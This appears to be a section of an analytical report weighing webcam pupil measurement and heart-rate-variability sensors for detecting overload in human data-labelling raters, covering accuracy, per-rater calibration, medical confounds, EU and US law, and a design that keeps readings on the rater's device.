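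These figures probably overstate how well webcams measure pupil size. According to *EyeDentify*, its most accurate program relied mainly on the area around the eye and hardly used the iris. The screen colours changed the light on people's faces as well as the size of their pupils, so a program could have estimated pupil size partly from the colour of the light on their skin. That would not work for detecting mental effort, which widens the pupil without changing the light. The pictures were also only 32 by 16 pixels per eye. If 32 pixels cover an eye about 30 mm wide, a half-millimetre dilation is about half a pixel.

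### Light and posture at home

Changes in light affect pupil size far more than mental effort does, so any system that measures pupils in a rater's home has to correct for them. A company can control the colours of its labelling page, but not the sunlight in a rater's room. A light sensor would help, though the correction would also require measuring how strongly that rater's pupils react to light.

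Looking down the page can also produce a false signal. *Safe and sensible preprocessing and baseline correction of pupil-size data* describes a set-up in which looking down increased the measured pupil size by 10%, about as much as the largest real change in an early memory experiment by Kahneman and Beatty. With a camera in that position, a rater could appear to be under more load at the bottom of every page. The error depends on the angle between the eye and the camera, so it may change when the rater slouches or tilts her laptop.

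### Chest straps and wristbands

Chest straps are much more accurate than optical sensors for HRV. In the athlete study, 95% of the strap's RMSSD readings should fall between 3.3 ms below and 4.0 ms above the ECG value. For the optical sensor, the range was 29.7 ms below to 23.7 ms above. If errors are independent from one reading to the next, a change from baseline measured with the optical sensor has a typical error of √2 × 13.6 ≈ 19 ms, which is three times the drop in the letter task. With the strap, the typical error is about 2.7 ms.

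A wrist sensor may do better than this if it makes similar errors each time, because the errors partly cancel out when a rater is compared with her own baseline. Casanova-Lizón, Sarabia and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse vs. R-R Interval*, found that a Garmin watch gave very consistent RMSSD readings within a session, even though they often differed widely from the ECG. But the participants were resting, and the watch's error depended on how high RMSSD was, so it could misstate the size of a change. In *Effects of Missing Data on Heart Rate Variability Measured From A Smartwatch*, a Garmin watch agreed poorly with a Polar heart monitor on RMSSD when people wore both in daily life, though only five people took part.

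The strap also works in busy conditions. In the aircraft simulations by Dias and colleagues, 93% of the two-minute windows gave usable HRV data, and 69 of the 72 clinicians had enough good data to analyse. Median ratings for different kinds of discomfort were between 5.9 and 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 100, where lower scores mean greater comfort. However, no scenario lasted more than half an hour, so the strap may still be irritating after a full shift. A rater at home would also have to put it on correctly without help.

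### Calibrating for each rater

Both signals need a personal baseline. For HRV, the rater could sit quietly for five minutes before work, as the clinicians did. For pupil size, she would look at fixed targets while the screen changed brightness, so the software could correct for gaze and light. She would also need to judge some easy and hard practice pairs to show how much her readings change with effort.

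That last step matters because people's bodies respond differently to similar work. During the simulations, heart rate rose 32% in clinicians with earlier training in air transport and 19% in those without it, though the two groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the work. A threshold of 25% above baseline would flag the typical trained clinician but not the typical untrained one.

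A system trained on one kind of task may not work well on another. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that classified workload with 95% accuracy at a single level of difficulty. Accuracy fell to 72% across levels of difficulty and to 54% across tasks. A rater may therefore need a separate calibration for each kind of task.

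It is unclear how often a rater would have to repeat the calibration and baseline measurements. *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (2026) points out that earlier tests of webcam gaze tracking often recalibrated after short intervals, and that none measured how accuracy drifted over time. Pupil measurements would need at least a new check whenever the rater moved her chair or the light changed. A resting heart baseline would need to be measured again every day, since coffee, exercise or a stressful morning can alter it.

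A five-minute baseline and a two-minute recalibration every 20 minutes would take about half an hour of a four-hour shift, enough time to label about ten more pairs at three minutes each.

### Raters the sensors would misread

Glasses can reflect light into the camera and hide part of the pupil. *EyeDentify* mostly left out people who wore glasses, and did not record eye colour. Dark irises are a particular problem for webcams because they contrast little with the pupil in ordinary light. Infrared trackers mostly avoid this because even dark irises reflect infrared light fairly well.

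Heart conditions can make HRV meaningless as a measure of effort. In atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, the intervals between heartbeats are irregular whether or not a person is thinking hard. A pacemaker may set the rhythm. Data cleaning can hide the problem by excluding these people. Dias and colleagues flagged any interval that differed from the previous one by more than 20%, and discarded windows with too many flagged or implausible intervals. This rule is a sensible way to remove sensor errors, but it would also discard many windows from a rater whose heart often produces extra beats.

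Medicines can affect either signal. Beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and some heart conditions, slow the heart and can raise HRV. Some antidepressants and allergy medicines block the parasympathetic signals that narrow the pupil and slow the heart, so they can widen the pupils and lower HRV. A personal baseline would not correct for a dose that wears off during the shift or for a medicine that weakens the response to effort.

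A company could exempt raters whom the sensors misread, but those raters might have to reveal a medical condition to explain why they need the exemption. If monitored raters got more work or better pay, the exemption would also penalize those who used it.

### What the law allows

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Two days later, the Commission approved guidelines for interpreting it. They are not binding, so courts may disagree with them.

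The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban broadly. "Workplace" includes virtual spaces, and contractors have the same protection as employees, so the ban would still cover a rater who works remotely or is paid per task. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, and the guidelines count eye tracking, heartbeats and typing patterns as biometric data.

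The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition at work, but whether the ban covers an overload sensor depends mainly on what the system infers. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain, so detecting it is not emotion recognition. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that suggests breaks to tired pilots or drivers. But they say employers may not measure boredom, or anxiety based on stress levels, unless a lapse would be dangerous, for example around hazardous machines or chemicals. Monitoring raters to prevent bad preference labels is unlikely to qualify for this safety exception, because it protects only life and health.

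Overload falls between these cases. It is not an emotion in the ordinary sense, and the guidelines do not discuss mental effort separately. But they treat a system that infers students' interest and attention as prohibited emotion recognition, which suggests that a detector for disengaged raters would be risky. Calling the system a fatigue detector might not solve the problem, because pupil size and HRV respond to stress as well as fatigue, and a company would struggle to show that it was measuring only fatigue.

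The European Commission says that employers may not monitor general stress levels on health or safety grounds, and that systems to detect burnout or depression at work remain prohibited. Wanting to protect raters is therefore not enough to justify monitoring their stress, even though some read violent or abusive text and a sensor might show when they need help.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds further limits. It defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, as data that can identify a person, so pupil size alone might not qualify. Heart recordings may still count as health data, which has special protection, because they can reveal an irregular rhythm. Explicit consent is one legal basis for using health data, but it must be freely given, which is doubtful when a rater could lose work by refusing.

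The Platform Work Directive, which applies from December 2026, bars digital labor platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. Mental overload is arguably a psychological state even if it is not an emotion, so this rule may be stricter than the AI Act for crowdworking platforms.

American rules vary by state. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting identifiers such as scans of a person's iris or face geometry. It does not list heartbeats or pupil size. But webcam software usually has to map the face to find the eyes, and the software used for *EyeDentify* locates 478 points on it. A court might count that map as a scan of face geometry. The law also lets employers make consent a condition of employment, so raters may be told about monitoring without having a real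 chance to refuse it.

### Who gains from monitoring

Raters could benefit if the readings led to shorter sessions, paid breaks or fewer difficult pairs in a row. Ling and colleagues' experiment with English-test raters suggests that a company would benefit too, because raters on shorter shifts and sessions were more accurate on average. But that experiment used a timetable and no sensors, so a company that already knows long sessions are a problem can shorten them without measuring heart rate or pupil size.

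The main danger is that a company uses the same readings to decide whom to pay or keep. In the invented example of an overload flag, 186 of the 250 flagged labels were right. If the company refused to pay for flagged labels, raters would go unpaid for nearly three correct labels for every wrong one. Raters with unusual heart rhythms or strong pupil responses could lose pay repeatedly.

Penalties would also give raters a reason to change the readings. A rater could breathe slowly to raise her RMSSD, which would take some of her attention away from the answers. The European Commission warns that continuous monitoring with wearable devices may increase stress at work. If so, monitoring would add to the strain it was meant to detect, and a baseline recorded under observation would not show how the rater responds when nobody is watching.

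### Keeping the readings with the rater

A safer design would process the readings on the rater's own device, delete them at the end of the session and send nothing to the company. If the signals suggested fatigue for several minutes, the device could recommend a break. A false alarm would then briefly interrupt the rater but not reduce her pay. The company would also have to pay for breaks and leave them out of performance reviews, because otherwise a record of who took breaks could reveal much the same information as the sensor.

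The guidelines offer some legal support for this approach. They would allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, provided that the results are not shared with personnel managers and cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion. A private prompt to take a break is a slightly different use, but it would also keep the readings out of decisions about the worker.

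Evidence that break prompts would help is limited. Of the 75 studies of workload-sensing systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, only seven tested a system that responded to people's workload as they worked. Several of the seven reported lower workload and better performance. In one driving simulation with 24 people, software used gaze and steering data to adjust how strongly it helped with steering. Drivers reported less workload and kept to their lane better than with a system that did not adapt. Unlike steering help, however, a break prompt interrupts the task without making it easier.

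Mohamed Selim and colleagues cite evidence that frequent requests for feedback frustrate people and increase their mental load, and frequent break prompts might do the same. Researchers could test whether the sensor is useful by prompting some raters based on their readings and giving others the same number of prompts at random times. If both groups did equally well, a simple timer would be enough.
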